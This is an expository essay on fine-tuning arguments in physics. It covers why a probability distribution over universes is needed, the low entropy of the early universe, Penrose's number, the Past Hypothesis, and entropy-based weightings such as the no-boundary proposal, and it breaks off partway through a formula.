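# Fine-Tuning in Physics: The Need for a Distribution over Universes

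## What a fine-tuning claim says and what it needs

Physicists call a theory fine-tuned when it can account for an observation only with a suspiciously precise assumption. For example, Mercury never appears more than 28 degrees from the Sun when seen from Earth, and Venus never more than 47. As Barnes (2021) points out in *The Fine-Tuning of the Universe for Life*, Ptolemy's Earth-centred model can reproduce these limits, but only by assuming that the small circles on which the two planets travel have their centres on a line joining the Earth to the Sun. Nothing else in the model requires this. In a Sun-centred model, the limits follow directly because both planets circle the Sun inside the Earth's orbit. Barnes treats a suspiciously precise assumption as a reason to be wary of a theory and to look for a better one, though the theory may still be right.

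In modern physics, the inputs usually suspected of fine-tuning are the constants of nature and the initial conditions of the universe. The constants are numbers in the laws, such as particle masses and the strengths of forces, that physicists have to measure because no known theory predicts them. The initial conditions are the arrangement of matter and energy in the very early universe, which the laws leave largely undetermined.

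Physicists use "fine-tuned" in two senses. Sometimes they mean that a small change in a constant or an initial condition would make a large difference to what follows, as in the definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fine-Tuning*. At other times they mean that the universe was unlikely to have the feature it has. Here "sensitivity" means the first, and "fine-tuned" means improbable under a stated distribution over possible universes. A distribution is a rule that divides a total probability of one among the possibilities.

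### Sensitivity and improbability

Phillip Helbig's *Life, the Multiverse, and Fine-Tuning* argues that much of the disagreement over fine-tuning comes from conflating these two properties. Helbig uses "fine-tuned" only for sensitivity, and he shows with everyday examples that a thing can have either property without the other.

| | Improbable | Not improbable |
|---|---|---|
| **Sensitive** | The radius of the Earth's orbit | A working pocket watch |
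| **Not sensitive** | Winning the lottery | The masses of stars |

A slightly larger or smaller orbit would be disastrous for life on Earth, and most planets do not orbit their star at such a distance. Rearranging a watch's parts even a little stops it, but almost every watch we find runs. Any given lottery draw is improbable, but the result matters little to anyone except the winner. The physics of stars limits their masses to between about 0.08 and 150 times that of the Sun, and a few stars of 0.005 or 2,000 solar masses would hardly alter the galaxy around them.

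In all four examples, the judgment about probability relies on a population of planets, watches, lottery draws or stars, and it depends on the choice of population. A working watch is ordinary among the watches in people's pockets, but it would be extremely rare among all the ways of throwing the same springs and gears into a case. The judgment about sensitivity needs no population, since a watchmaker can make it with one watch and knowledge of how it works.

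In physics, too, an outcome can be improbable without being sensitive to its parameters. Physicists often express sensitivity as the percentage by which an outcome changes when a parameter changes by one per cent. *What Naturalness Measures* (Profumo, 2026) applies this measure to the axion, a hypothetical particle that might make up dark matter. In the simplest account, the amount of dark matter grows roughly as the square of an angle that describes where the axion field started out in the early universe. A one per cent change in the angle therefore changes the amount by about two per cent, which is a low sensitivity, whether the angle is near 1 radian or near 0.003. Some versions of the theory need an angle of about 0.003. If every angle from −π to π is equally likely, the probability of starting that close to zero is 0.003/π, or roughly one in a thousand. Only the probability calculation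 requires an assumption about how likely the different angles were.

Sensitivity depends partly on which quantities are chosen as inputs. For another dark-matter candidate, Profumo obtains a sensitivity of about 1.3 when he uses the relative difference between two particle masses as the input, and about 48 when he uses the masses themselves. Still, anyone who has the theory can calculate both figures and state which input each one uses.

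The opposite combination, sensitive but not improbable, would hold for the whole universe if the constants could not have had other values. The distribution would then put all its probability on the observed values. Fred Adams, in *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe* (2019), notes that all universes would then have the same constants. A calculation showing that slightly different constants would leave no stable atomic nuclei would still be correct, but it would not show that stable nuclei had been unlikely.

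### Possibilities, a measure and a grouping

According to *In What Sense Is the Early Universe Fine-Tuned?* (Carroll, 2014), calling an observed state of the universe improbable requires a space of states that the universe might have been in, a measure on that space, and a way of grouping the states into kinds (coarse-graining). A measure assigns sizes to sets of possibilities. It gives probabilities only if the total size is finite and we assume that the universe's state was selected according to the measure.

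Suppose a dial can take any value between 0 and 1, and a universe forms stars only if its dial reads below 0.001. The space of possibilities is the interval from 0 to 1, and the grouping puts readings below 0.001 into one kind and the rest into another. The grouping is needed because under a smooth distribution every exact reading has probability zero, whether it is 0.0004 or 0.7, so probability cannot distinguish one exact reading from another. The same difficulty affects whole universes. Barrett, Chen and Lopez-Wild (2026) observe in *Algorithmic Randomness and Physical Typicality* that every possible world normally belongs to some set of measure zero, so the measure alone cannot determine whether a particular world is typical.

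The probability of a star-forming reading on the dial depends on the measure. A uniform distribution gives equal probability to intervals of equal length, so readings below 0.001 have a probability of 0.001. A distribution that is uniform in the logarithm gives equal probability to each factor of ten. If it runs from one millionth to 1, three of its six factors of ten lie below 0.001, so the probability is 0.5. If it starts at a millionth of a millionth instead, nine of its twelve factors of ten lie below 0.001, and the probability is 0.75. The lower limit cannot be zero, because the range would then contain infinitely many factors of ten. Unbounded ranges raise a similar difficulty for the real constants. Although the dial and the stars work the same way in every case, a physicist using the uniform distribution would call the star-forming universe a thousand-to-one accident, while one using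 a logarithmic distribution would see nothing to explain.

Sabine Hossenfelder's main complaint in *Screams for Explanation* (2018) is that physicists who worry about very small numbers commonly assume a distribution about as wide as 1, mostly without stating it, and then conclude that they should expect a number near 1. Had they assumed a width of 10<sup>−14</sup>, they would have concluded that numbers of about 10<sup>−14</sup> are typical. A particle physicist might object that such a narrow distribution is itself fine-tuned. Hossenfelder answers that this only raises the question of how probable each distribution is, and so on without end. Her complaint is strong against anyone who leaves the distribution unstated, but weaker against a physicist who states one and has a reason for it that does not come from the conclusion.

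Grouping outcomes into kinds can also cause trouble. When you toss a fair coin 100 times, every sequence has the same probability, about 8 in 10<sup>31</sup>. A hundred heads looks extraordinary because "all heads" is a kind with one member, while about 96 per cent of all sequences belong to the kind "between 40 and 60 heads". But after seeing any sequence, someone could invent a kind that contains only that sequence. Helbig's practical remedy is to count a case as special if people had discussed it as special before anyone observed it. Carroll groups together states of the universe that no large-scale observation could tell apart. He finds this usually unproblematic, but advises care with the curvature of space.

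### One universe, one value

A physicist can write down the possibilities and groupings, but the measure is harder to justify because we can observe only one universe.

1. To say that a value was improbable is to say where it falls in a distribution.
2. With dice or planets, one can estimate the distribution by counting how often each outcome turns up.
3. The universe supplies one value of each constant and one initial state. A single value fixes no frequency.
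4. The same value is compatible with countless distributions, some of which make it rare and others common.
5. The distribution must therefore come from somewhere other than the observed value.

Profumo writes that an observer inside the universe may adopt a distribution, but that no measurement available to that observer makes one distribution uniquely correct. George Ellis, in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, doubts more generally whether probability makes much sense for a single object that we cannot compare with any other.

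A single reading of the dial does little to settle which distribution it came from. A reading of 0.0004 is consistent with a uniform distribution, a logarithmic one, and a narrow spike at 0.0004, which fits best of all. If we always chose the best fit, we would always choose the spike, and no reading would ever count as improbable. *Is Cosmological Tuning Fine or Coarse?* (2021) addresses this by restricting the choice to a family of distributions in advance. It reports the largest probability that any member of the family gives to a life-permitting universe. This upper limit is more cautious than a figure from one favoured distribution, but it holds only for that family, and including such a spike would raise it to one.

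Some physicists think the worry about a single case would also rule out reasonable inferences. In *Inflationary Models and Connections to Particle Physics*, Alan Guth, who proposed cosmic inflation, says we should be equally surprised by three events that each have a probability of about one in a million: twenty heads in a row from a fair coin, twenty heads from twenty fair coins tossed together once, and a zero on a single spin of a roulette wheel with a million slots. The roulette wheel involves no repetition, but he thinks the result should surprise us just as much. He applies this to the density of the universe. If a theory gave a probability of one in a million that the density differs from a certain value by more than one per cent, and astronomers found that it did, they would have good reason to question the theory.

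Guth is right, and his point limits what the argument from a single value can show. One observation can count heavily against a distribution that somebody has already stated. In each of his examples, however, the set-up supplies the distribution and the observation only tests it: the coins are fair, the wheel has its divisions, and the cosmological theory has made its prediction.

Helbig instead calls the unknown distribution a red herring, because some values need explaining whatever their probability. Anyone who saw 100 heads in a row would rightly conclude that the coin was biased, even though every other sequence is just as improbable for a fair coin. People do reason this way about coins, but the conclusion depends on knowing that biased coins exist and readily produce long runs of heads. They are comparing two explanations by how probable each makes the result. For a constant of nature,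 it is often unclear what the rival explanation would be or how probable it would make the observed value.

Guessing at a missing distribution has led to mistakes before. If the Earth moves around the Sun, nearby stars should appear to shift during the year. Early astronomers saw no shift, which meant that the stars had to be enormously far away if the Earth moved, and critics used this as an argument against the Earth's motion. Hossenfelder points out that these critics had no distribution of stellar distances and had assumed that stars should be about as far from the planets as the planets are from one another. Astronomers now understand how stars form and how far apart they usually are, and the Sun's distance from its neighbours is ordinary. She accepts arguments that something is improbable where the statistics exist, as they do for galaxies and planetary systems.

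### A real ensemble, or a state of belief

If we cannot get the distribution by observing one universe, it might come from a real collection of universes, from rational belief, or from the laws of physics. "Improbable" has a somewhat different meaning in each case.

Suppose first that many universes exist and that the constants vary among them. A distribution over this ensemble would then describe something physical, as the distribution of planetary distances does. Helbig thinks it sensible to speak of probabilities only when the parameters can come from an actual ensemble. With such an ensemble, the probabilities could be chances, which are probabilities that a physical process produces and that show up as frequencies when the process repeats. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why chance is hard to apply without such a process. On the usual understanding of physical possibility,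 only the actual laws and constants are physically possible, so the actual constants have a physical probability of one and all others have zero. These probabilities could be different if a random process in the early universe had fixed the constants.

It is hard to know whether the ensemble exists and what it contains. Ellis, Kirchner and Stoeger, in *Multiverses and physical cosmology*, compare the problem to drawing a single ball from an urn and trying to decide whether the urn held one ball or infinitely many. They doubt that statistical arguments can settle this. Even if we grant the ensemble, Adams says we also need to know which parameters vary, how probable their values are, and how selection effects bear on what anyone observes. A selection effect is a bias that arises because observers exist only where conditions allow them.

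Someone who doubts that other universes exist can treat the probabilities as credences, or rational degrees of belief. A credence doesn't require physical randomness. For example, a historian can think it 70 per cent likely that a letter is genuine. According to a rule that the philosopher David Lewis named the Principal Principle, a person who knows the chance of an event, and has no better information, should believe in the event to the same degree. In cosmology, no one knows the chance that a constant has a given value, or whether there is such a chance, so the credence has to be justified without it. People disagree about whether such a credence is good enough, most sharply in the case of the Higgs boson's mass.

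Barnes treats probabilities as measures of plausibility and works out what fine-tuning means on that view. The calculation needs a prior for the theory, which is its credence before counting the evidence in question, and a prior over the values of any constant that the theory leaves open. The probability of the evidence under the theory is an average over these values. In the simplest case, the constant is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range *R*, and only values in a small range Δα agree with the evidence. The evidence then has a probability of Δα/*R*, and it makes the theory less plausible relative to any rival under which the evidence was more probable.

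The Bayes factor measures how strongly evidence favours one hypothesis over another. It is the probability of the evidence under the first hypothesis divided by its probability under the second. Suppose we learn only that the dial stands below 0.001. The uniform hypothesis gave this a probability of 0.001 and the logarithmic one gave it 0.5, so the Bayes factor is 500 in favour of the logarithmic hypothesis. Someone who initially thought the logarithmic hypothesis 100 times less likely than the uniform one should now think it five times more likely. As Guth would expect, one reading has shifted belief a long way, but it could do so only because both distributions were specified beforehand.

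One proposal for choosing the prior over the constant is to use the maximum-entropy distribution, the one that assumes least beyond what one knows. If one knows only that a quantity lies in a finite interval, this distribution is uniform. But one must still choose which quantity should be uniform. Someone who knows nothing about the dial knows nothing about its logarithm either, and the two uniform distributions gave 0.001 and 0.5. Ellis makes the related point that one can change results of this kind by changing assumptions made before any physics comes in. Treating the probability as a credence removes the need for other universes, but that alone does not require two careful people to adopt the same distribution.

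### A measure from the laws: the box of gas

The remaining source is physics itself, and the standard case in which it works is a box of gas. If a closed box holds 100 molecules, an exact state of the gas specifies three position and three momentum numbers for each molecule, or 600 numbers in all. Phase space is the set of all exact states the system could be in, so each state of this gas is a point in a 600-dimensional space. An observer who sees only the density and temperature could not tell most of these states apart. States that look alike on a large scale form a macrostate, and the entropy of the gas is the logarithm of the phase-space volume of its macrostate.

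Joel Lebowitz, in *Statistical Mechanics*, considers a thin gas that a wall confines to the left half of a box. Removing the wall gives each molecule twice as much room, so the volume of phase space grows by a factor of 2 for every molecule, as Sheldon Goldstein notes in *Boltzmann's Approach to Statistical Mechanics*. For 100 molecules the factor is 2<sup>100</sup>, about 1.3 × 10<sup>30</sup>. All the molecules are therefore in the left half of the box in only about 8 in 10<sup>31</sup> of the gas's possible arrangements. Entropy increases by the logarithm of 2<sup>100</sup>, which is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.

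These are statements about volume, but two facts justify reading the volumes as probabilities. First, the motion of the molecules carries any region of phase space into another region of the same volume, which makes volume a natural measure for these laws. Second, experimenters can test the measure. With ten molecules, all of them should be in the left half in one snapshot out of 1,024, so a few hundred thousand snapshots, taken far enough apart in time, would show whether the measure is right. Nobody could test the figure for 100 molecules this way, because even at a million independent snapshots a second, it would take about 4 × 10<sup>16</sup> years on average to find all of them in the left half once, which is about three million times the age of the universe. Physicists trust that figure because the same measure gives correct predictions for small numbers of molecules and for the everyday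 behaviour of gases.

Carroll proposes to treat the early universe by the same method. He finds it "a bit defeatist" to say that we have no right to any expectations because we have seen only one universe. The universe is a physical system, so one can look for a sensible measure on its possible states and ask whether the actual state is typical. He wants clues to physics that is still missing, and does not claim that this gives a reliable theory of what universes should be like. Roger Penrose also compared volumes of phase space to get his well-known figure for how improbable the early universe's low entropy is.

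Carroll acknowledges that the comparison with the gas has limits. A gas left alone for long enough reaches high entropy because almost every starting state evolves that way, whereas a claim about the beginning of the universe concerns the starting state itself. The universe had no earlier period in which to settle down, and no one can prepare a second universe and look again. The initial state, like the gas, therefore has a measure based on the laws of physics, but we cannot repeat it to test whether that measure gives the right probabilities. The constants have neither such a measure nor repetition. In established physics, the electron's mass does not move through a range of possible values as molecules move through phase space, so no motion preserves a volume that could serve as the measure.

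## The low entropy of the early universe

The low entropy of the early universe is more like the box of gas than any other feature that physicists call fine-tuned. Physicists can estimate this entropy from our universe alone, without knowing how probable it was. The entropies below are pure numbers, as with the gas, and refer to the observable universe (the part from which light has had time to reach us) unless another region is named.

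### Early, present and maximum entropy

For its first few hundred thousand years, the universe contained a hot, nearly uniform gas. Carroll takes its entropy to be roughly the number of its particles, about 10<sup>88</sup>, most of them photons and neutrinos. A more careful estimate uses the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from that period. The entropy of thermal radiation in a given volume depends only on its temperature, and at the observed 2.725 degrees above absolute zero it is about 1.5 billion per cubic metre. Egan and Lineweaver (2009), in *A Larger Estimate of the Entropy of the Universe*, multiply this by the volume of the observable universe, 3.65 × 10<sup>80</sup> cubic metres, and get 5.4 × 10<sup>89</sup>. Neutrinos add almost as much again, for a total of about 10<sup>90</sup>. Expansion cools and dilutes the radiation but leaves its total entropy nearly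 unchanged, so the same figure holds for the early universe. The factor of about 100 between the two estimates does not affect the arguments that follow.

Most of today's entropy is in black holes. The entropy of a black hole is proportional to the area *A* of its horizon, the surface from inside which nothing can escape:

*S* = *c*³*A*/4*Għ* = 4π*GM*²/*ħc*

Here *M* is the mass of the black hole, *G* is Newton's constant, *c* is the speed of light and *ħ* is Planck's constant divided by 2π. Because the entropy grows as the square of the mass, large black holes contribute far more entropy than small ones. A black hole of one solar mass has an entropy of about 10<sup>77</sup>. The black hole at the centre of the Milky Way, with about four million solar masses, has an entropy of about 1.7 × 10<sup>90</sup>, more than the combined entropy of all the photons and neutrinos in the observable universe.

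According to *Biocosmology* (2022), Roger Penrose made an early estimate of 10<sup>101</sup> for the total entropy by treating the Milky Way's black hole as typical. But the black hole in the galaxy M87 has about six billion solar masses, and so as much entropy as two million of the Milky Way's. Egan and Lineweaver instead used measurements of the number of black holes of each mass, and got 3.1 × 10<sup>104</sup>. The often-quoted figure of 10<sup>103</sup> matches their result for the smaller region inside our event horizon, the boundary beyond which nothing happening now will ever be visible to us.

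To find how large the entropy could have been, Penrose imagined all the matter collected into one black hole. With 10<sup>80</sup> protons and neutrons, a common round figure, the hole would have about 8 × 10<sup>22</sup> solar masses, and the formula gives an entropy of roughly 10<sup>123</sup>. But the expansion of the universe is accelerating, so distant galaxies will separate and never fall together. Carroll therefore also considers the state the universe is heading towards, nearly empty space surrounded by an event horizon. The area formula applies to this horizon too. Profumo, Colombo-Murphy and colleagues (2024), in *A New Census of the Universe's Entropy*, put its present radius at 16.7 billion light years and its entropy at 3.0 × 10<sup>122</sup>. They assume that the energy of empty space stays constant for ever. If it decayed, there might be no event horizon. *Dark Energy, Anthropic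 Selection Effects, Entropy and Life* (2010) applies a separate theoretical limit on entropy to the region that is now the observable universe and finds that the limit levels off near 10<sup>123</sup>.

| Entropy of | Egan and Lineweaver | Profumo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Microwave background | 5.4 × 10<sup>89</sup> | 5.2 × 10<sup>89</sup> |
| Neutrinos | 5.2 × 10<sup>89</sup> | 5.1 × 10<sup>89</sup> |
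| Supermassive black holes | 3.1 × 10<sup>104</sup> | 8.6 × 10<sup>101</sup> in the calculation, 1.8 × 10<sup>103</sup> in the summary |
| Event horizon | 2.6 × 10<sup>122</sup> | 3.0 × 10<sup>122</sup> |

The estimates for radiation agree closely, while those for black holes differ by a factor of up to several hundred. By all of these estimates, the early entropy was far below the present entropy, which is far below the maximum.

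### Penrose's number

To turn an entropy back into a phase-space volume, one raises *e* to the power of the entropy. The early macrostate therefore fills this fraction of the volume available at maximum entropy:

*e*<sup>10<sup>88</sup></sup> / *e*<sup>10<sup>123</sup></sup> = *e*<sup>10<sup>88</sup> − 10<sup>123</sup></sup> ≈ *e*<sup>−10<sup>123</sup></sup>

The early entropy can be ignored because subtracting 10<sup>88</sup> from 10<sup>123</sup> hardly changes it. Converted from powers of *e* to powers of ten, the fraction is one part in 10 to the power 4 × 10<sup>122</sup>, which Penrose rounds to one part in 10<sup>10<sup>123</sup></sup>. The entropy gap here is about 10<sup>123</sup>, compared with about 69 for the 100 molecules confined to half a box.

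Penrose's number would be practically the same if the early universe had had today's entropy of 10<sup>103</sup>. By this measure, the present universe, with its galaxies and black holes, also occupies an extremely small part of phase space. The number therefore depends almost entirely on how much entropy a giant black hole or an event horizon would have, and hardly at all on how smooth the early universe was.

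Penrose argues that the early universe's entropy can fairly be compared with the maximum for a much larger universe, because a universe's size is part of its state (quoted in Wallace 2009, *Gravity, entropy, and cosmology*). Phase space already contains small and large universes and does not grow with time. Carroll agrees, because the early and late universe are the same physical system with the same possible states, and the laws that connect them are presumably reversible.

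### From a small volume to a low probability

Defining the early universe's entropy already involves states that never occurred, namely the other exact states in the same macrostate. Defining its maximum entropy also involves arrangements that the same matter could have had under the same laws. Neither definition specifies how the actual state was selected.

A pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10<sup>67</sup> possible orders. Only one is the manufacturer's order, yet people who open new packs find it nearly every time. The number of orders gives the probability of finding that one only if someone has shuffled the pack.

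Penrose pictures a Creator choosing a universe by sticking a pin into phase space, and uses his number to describe how precisely the Creator must aim. If the pin landed at random, with equal chances for equal volumes, the probability of hitting the early macrostate would be one in 10<sup>10<sup>123</sup></sup>, but nobody knows that our universe was selected by any such random process.

The molecules of a gas keep moving, so their arrangement keeps changing. *Thermal gravity, black holes and cosmological entropy* gives the usual assumption, ergodicity, which is that a system left alone for long enough spends time in each region of phase space in proportion to its volume. If the Big Bang was the first state of the universe, there was no earlier time for this to happen. The assumption could apply if the Big Bang came late in a much longer history, as in Ludwig Boltzmann's suggestion that the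 ordered world is a chance fluctuation, but observers should then expect to see much less order than we do.

Someone who knew only the laws might also assign credence in proportion to phase-space volume, because the motion preserves volume. But volume preservation guarantees only that an even distribution stays even, not that the distribution was even at the start.

### The Past Hypothesis and the Statistical Postulate

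In *Time and Chance* (2000), the philosopher David Albert explains why statistical mechanics needs an assumption about the beginning of the universe. The basic laws of physics work equally well in both directions of time. Most of the exact states compatible with a half-melted ice cube in a glass of water lead to a more melted cube later. Because the laws work the same way in reverse, most of those states also came from a more melted cube earlier, which would mean that the ice formed spontaneously out of the water. Applied to the whole world, this reasoning implies that fossils formed by chance and that dinosaurs never existed.

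Albert avoids this result by adding two assumptions to the laws. The Past Hypothesis is that the universe began in a particular macrostate of low entropy, which cosmologists have to identify. The Statistical Postulate is that, among the exact states in that macrostate, probability is proportional to phase-space volume. If *M* is the initial macrostate, the probability that the exact initial state lay in some region *A* is

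*P*(*A*) = volume of the part of *A* inside *M* / volume of *M*

For almost all of the states in *M*, entropy rises afterwards, ice melts, and fossils come from animals.

Setting *A* equal to *M* shows that, on Albert's assumptions, the early universe had low entropy with probability one. Those assumptions therefore cannot make a low-entropy beginning improbable. Penrose's number comes from dividing by the volume of the whole phase space, which keeps the Statistical Postulate but drops the Past Hypothesis. Using the postulate without the hypothesis also gave a false history for ice cubes and fossils. The success of statistical mechanics is therefore evidence for the distribution inside *M*, but not for extending it to the rest of phase space.

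Penrose can accept all this and treat his number as a test of the hypothesis that the initial state was selected at random by volume. Under that hypothesis, a beginning like ours would have had a probability of one in 10<sup>10<sup>123</sup></sup>. Almost any rival hypothesis that gives our beginning a reasonable probability would be favored over random selection by an enormous Bayes factor. Penrose proposed one such rival, a law that the Weyl curvature was zero at the Big Bang. Weyl curvature is the part of spacetime curvature that can exist even where there is no matter. It vanishes in a perfectly uniform universe and is large around concentrated masses. The number is then overwhelming evidence against random selection by volume, and it would make the early universe surprising only to someone who had expected random selection.

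The interpretation of the observations from which the argument starts also relies on the Past Hypothesis. The microwave background has the same temperature in every direction to about one part in 100,000, so cosmologists conclude that the early universe was smooth. Carroll points out that an uneven early universe could produce the same sky if light from different directions were stretched by different amounts that happened to cancel the unevenness. In the phase-space measure, uneven beginnings with such cancellations are more numerous than smooth ones. Cosmologists ignore them because they already assume something like the Past Hypothesis, just as anyone who sees a half-melted ice cube assumes that it was larger before.

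### Gravity, and whether the universe has an entropy

The early gas appears to have been in thermal equilibrium, which is normally the state of highest entropy. Penrose, Albert and the philosopher Huw Price argue that entropy could still rise because gravity pulls matter into clumps and clumping raises entropy, which makes a uniform spread of matter a state of low entropy.

Wallace thinks this answer is partly wrong. When a cloud of gas contracts under gravity, it heats up but occupies less space, and the loss of space lowers its entropy more than the heating raises it. He roughly estimates that most ordinary matter has gone into stars since the universe was 300,000 years old, and that this has lowered the matter's entropy by about 25 per particle. Total entropy still rises, because the contracting gas gives off radiation that carries away more entropy than the gas loses.

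Black holes are the exception. Wallace imagines two or three solar masses of iron in a box a hundred light years across. The iron collapses into a neutron star and fills the box with radiation, which has about 10<sup>16</sup> times as much entropy as the star. If a little more matter then turns the star into a black hole, its entropy increases by a factor of more than 10<sup>20</sup>, and the black hole contains nearly all the entropy in the box.

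Wallace also disputes the claim that the smoothness of the early gas is the source of the low entropy around us. A star like the Sun contracts for about ten million years and then shines for about ten billion years by fusing hydrogen into helium, so most of the entropy it produces comes from fusion. The hydrogen is available because the early universe expanded too fast for all of its matter to fuse. Above about 10<sup>11</sup> degrees, separate protons and neutrons were the equilibrium state. As the temperature fell, equilibrium required fusion, but the gas thinned out before more than a quarter of the matter had fused. Gravity later brought the leftover hydrogen together and ignited it. Wallace compares gravity to the spark needed to ignite a mixture of hydrogen and oxygen, where the energy comes from the mixture rather than the spark.

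This changes the explanation of why ice melts and the Sun shines, but it doesn't change Penrose's number. Wallace takes no position on whether the early state was improbable, and he notes that the entropy of gravity itself would matter for that question because of black holes.

The philosopher John Earman doubts that the early universe's entropy can be given a number. As Wallace reports his argument, physicists have almost no idea how to do statistical mechanics for general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, and may have none until they have a quantum theory of gravity. Earman therefore calls claims about gravitational entropy "not even false", because they are too ill-defined to be wrong. He would restrict the second law to regions small enough for gravity to be negligible.

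Some technical papers support this. Egan and Lineweaver write that nobody knows the entropy of a general gravitational field, and they count gravitational entropy only for black holes and for a thermal background of gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity. Bolejko and Stoeger (2013), in *Intermediate homogenization of the Universe and the problem of gravitational entropy*, studied model universes that become smoother for a while before growing lumpy again. Every definition of gravitational entropy they checked gave a decrease during the smoothing phase, although entropy should not decrease.

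Wallace replies that the entropy of the gravitational field isn't needed for most purposes. One can treat gravity as a force between particles in a large fixed region of the early universe and calculate the entropy of the matter in the usual way. This is a good defense of the figure of 10<sup>88</sup>, which describes an ordinary hot gas, but a weaker one of the maximum of 10<sup>123</sup>, which comes entirely from the area formula. That formula has strong theoretical support for black holes, but *Thermal gravity, black holes and cosmological entropy* sets aside the entropy of cosmic horizons as even harder to interpret. Earman's objection is therefore most serious for the maximum, which determines Penrose's number.

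### Whether the early state needs an explanation

Craig Callender, also a philosopher, accepts that the early state was special but denies that this calls for an explanation. He asks us to imagine learning that at the last moment of the universe all the imperial Fabergé eggs will be in one person's drawer. Scientists might adopt this as a hypothesis because it explains many otherwise miraculous movements of the eggs. It would still seem bizarre, and he grants that the Past Hypothesis is far stranger. But explanations have to stop somewhere, and he argues that an "improbable" initial condition is not always a serious mark against a theory. The Past Hypothesis already explains a great deal, including melting ice, fossils and stars.

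Defenders of this position sometimes add that explanation can naturally stop at initial conditions. Farr (2021), in *What's so special about initial conditions?*, calls this the "initialness defence", on which the state of the world at other times needs explaining but the initial state does not. Price objects to such double standards. He argues that because the laws do not distinguish the two directions of time, whatever counts as natural for one end of the universe should count as natural for the other. If astronomers found that all matter was heading for an extremely smooth collapse, they would want to know why, and Price thinks they should be equally curious about a smooth beginning. He also thinks the smooth early universe is the only anomaly needed to account for low entropy everywhere else, which makes it an unusually promising thing to explain.

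*Fine-tuning and the Second Law of Thermodynamics* (2018) gives a different reason not to worry about the low initial entropy. Because of gravity, a low-entropy beginning can be a smooth, homogeneous universe, which is simple and matches what astronomers observe, whereas without gravity it would have to be contrived. Carroll answers that simplicity and high entropy are unrelated, so a short description is no sign that a state is typical by volume. The universe was simple at the start, when its entropy was low, and will be simple again when it is nearly empty and its entropy is close to the maximum. Its present state is complicated and has an entropy in between.

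Price and Carroll give good reasons to look for an explanation, and Carroll later applied a measure to whole histories of the universe. But a reason to look for an explanation doesn't establish a probability. Someone can think the early state is worth investigating, as Price does, without believing that the universe was drawn at random from phase space. Callender's position also becomes harder to hold if someone finds a law from which the early state follows, since there would then be an explanation even if none was required.

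### Weighting universes by their entropy

Some cosmologists have tried to supply the missing selection rule by calculating how much weight each possible universe should get. In the best-known proposals, the weight grows exponentially with an entropy.

In 1983 James Hartle and Stephen Hawking proposed a quantum state for the whole universe. To find the amplitude for a given three-dimensional space, one adds up contributions from the four-dimensional geometries that end in that space and have no other boundary, and so no edge in the past. Squaring an amplitude gives a probability in quantum theory. The proposal is usually applied to inflation, a brief period of extremely fast expansion driven by the energy of a field. If this energy has density *V* when inflation begins, the weight is

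exp(24π²/*V*)

in units that set *c*, *ħ* and 8π*G* to one. The exponent is also the entropy of the event horizon in an empty universe with that energy density.

A proposed law about the quantum state justifies this weighting, so it does not depend on random selection by volume. Maldacena (2024), in *Comments on the no boundary wavefunction and slow roll inflation*, explains why the law is attractive. Physicists can find the lowest-energy state of a simple oscillator by letting time take imaginary values. The same technique predicts the small variations in density that inflation produces, and those predictions agree well with observation. Hartle and Hawking's proposal extends the technique from these variations to the overall shape of space.

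The prediction fails badly there. A smaller *V* gives a larger weight, so the most probable universe by far is an empty one with today's tiny vacuum energy. Even among universes that went through inflation, the most probable are those that inflated as little as possible. Maldacena calculates that making the universe smaller by a factor of *e* at the end of inflation multiplies its probability by about *e*<sup>10<sup>9</sup></sup>. Space should then be strongly curved, but the measured contribution of curvature is at most about 0.3 per cent. A selection effect does not help much, because a contribution of 10 per cent would hardly have changed the present universe, and observers could still have existed.

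Cosmologists have responded in several ways:

- Alexander Vilenkin's rival proposal has different boundary conditions, which reverse the sign of the exponent. *An inflationary cosmology from anti-de Sitter wormholes* (2024) notes that this favours a high *V* and a long period of inflation, but credits Hartle and Hawking's version with the correct ripples.
- Lehners and Quintin (2023), in *A small Universe*, keep the weighting and add a restriction on which geometries are allowed. The two effects pull in opposite directions, and together they favour a universe not much larger than the part we see.
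- Godet (2026), in *Inflation and topology from the no-boundary state*, replaces the spherical space of the usual calculation with a three-dimensional torus, in which a traveller who keeps going straight can return to the start. After summing over a family of such geometries, he finds that the weighting favours a large universe that has grown by a factor of at least about *e*<sup>250</sup>.

*Consistent Evaluation of the No-Boundary Proposal* (Abdalla, Antonini et al., 2026) argues that the familiar predictions come from an incomplete calculation. In quantum theory, the probability of finding a system in some state is the squared overlap of two vectors divided by the squares of their lengths. Dividing by the lengths keeps a state from seeming more probable just because its vector is long. Earlier work assumed that the vectors for different universes all had the same length. Abdalla and colleagues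 calculate the lengths by the same method as the overlaps and find that they vary enormously, in a way that cancels the differences in weight. Every closed universe then gets a probability of almost exactly one. These probabilities need not add up to one, because the vectors are nearly parallel and so do not represent mutually exclusive alternatives. On this calculation, the proposal does not predict an empty universe or any other particular kind. If the argument is right, the lengths also need to be calculated for Godet's universes, since a torus is a closed space too.

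Neil Turok and Latham Boyle (2022) use entropy more directly in *Gravitational entropy and the flatness, homogeneity and isotropy puzzles*. They begin with why the Earth is round. Mountains tend to sink because there are vastly more ways to spread their energy among atoms as heat than to keep it in the mountains. They suggest that the universe is similarly smooth and flat because far more microscopic states correspond to such a universe.

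To count the states, they use a method that Gibbons and Hawking applied to black holes. In ordinary physics, summing over histories that repeat after a fixed interval of imaginary time gives a sum over all states, each weighted according to its energy. In general relativity, the total energy of a closed universe, including gravity, is zero, so all the weights are equal. The sum therefore counts the states, and its logarithm is an entropy. Some physicists interpret Hartle and Hawking's calculation as giving an amplitude for a transition between states. Turok had previously argued that such an amplitude can never grow exponentially, whereas a count of states must do so if there are many of them. *De Sitter horizon entropy from a simplicial Lorentzian path integral* (2024) supports the use of such sums in a simpler case, since it recovers the expected entropy of a cosmic horizon from a calculation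 mostly in real time.

For a nearly flat universe with radiation and a cosmological constant, which is a fixed energy density of empty space, Turok and Boyle obtain a gravitational entropy of

*S*<sub>g</sub> ≈ 2.18 *S*<sub>r</sub> *S*<sub>Λ</sub><sup>1/4</sup>

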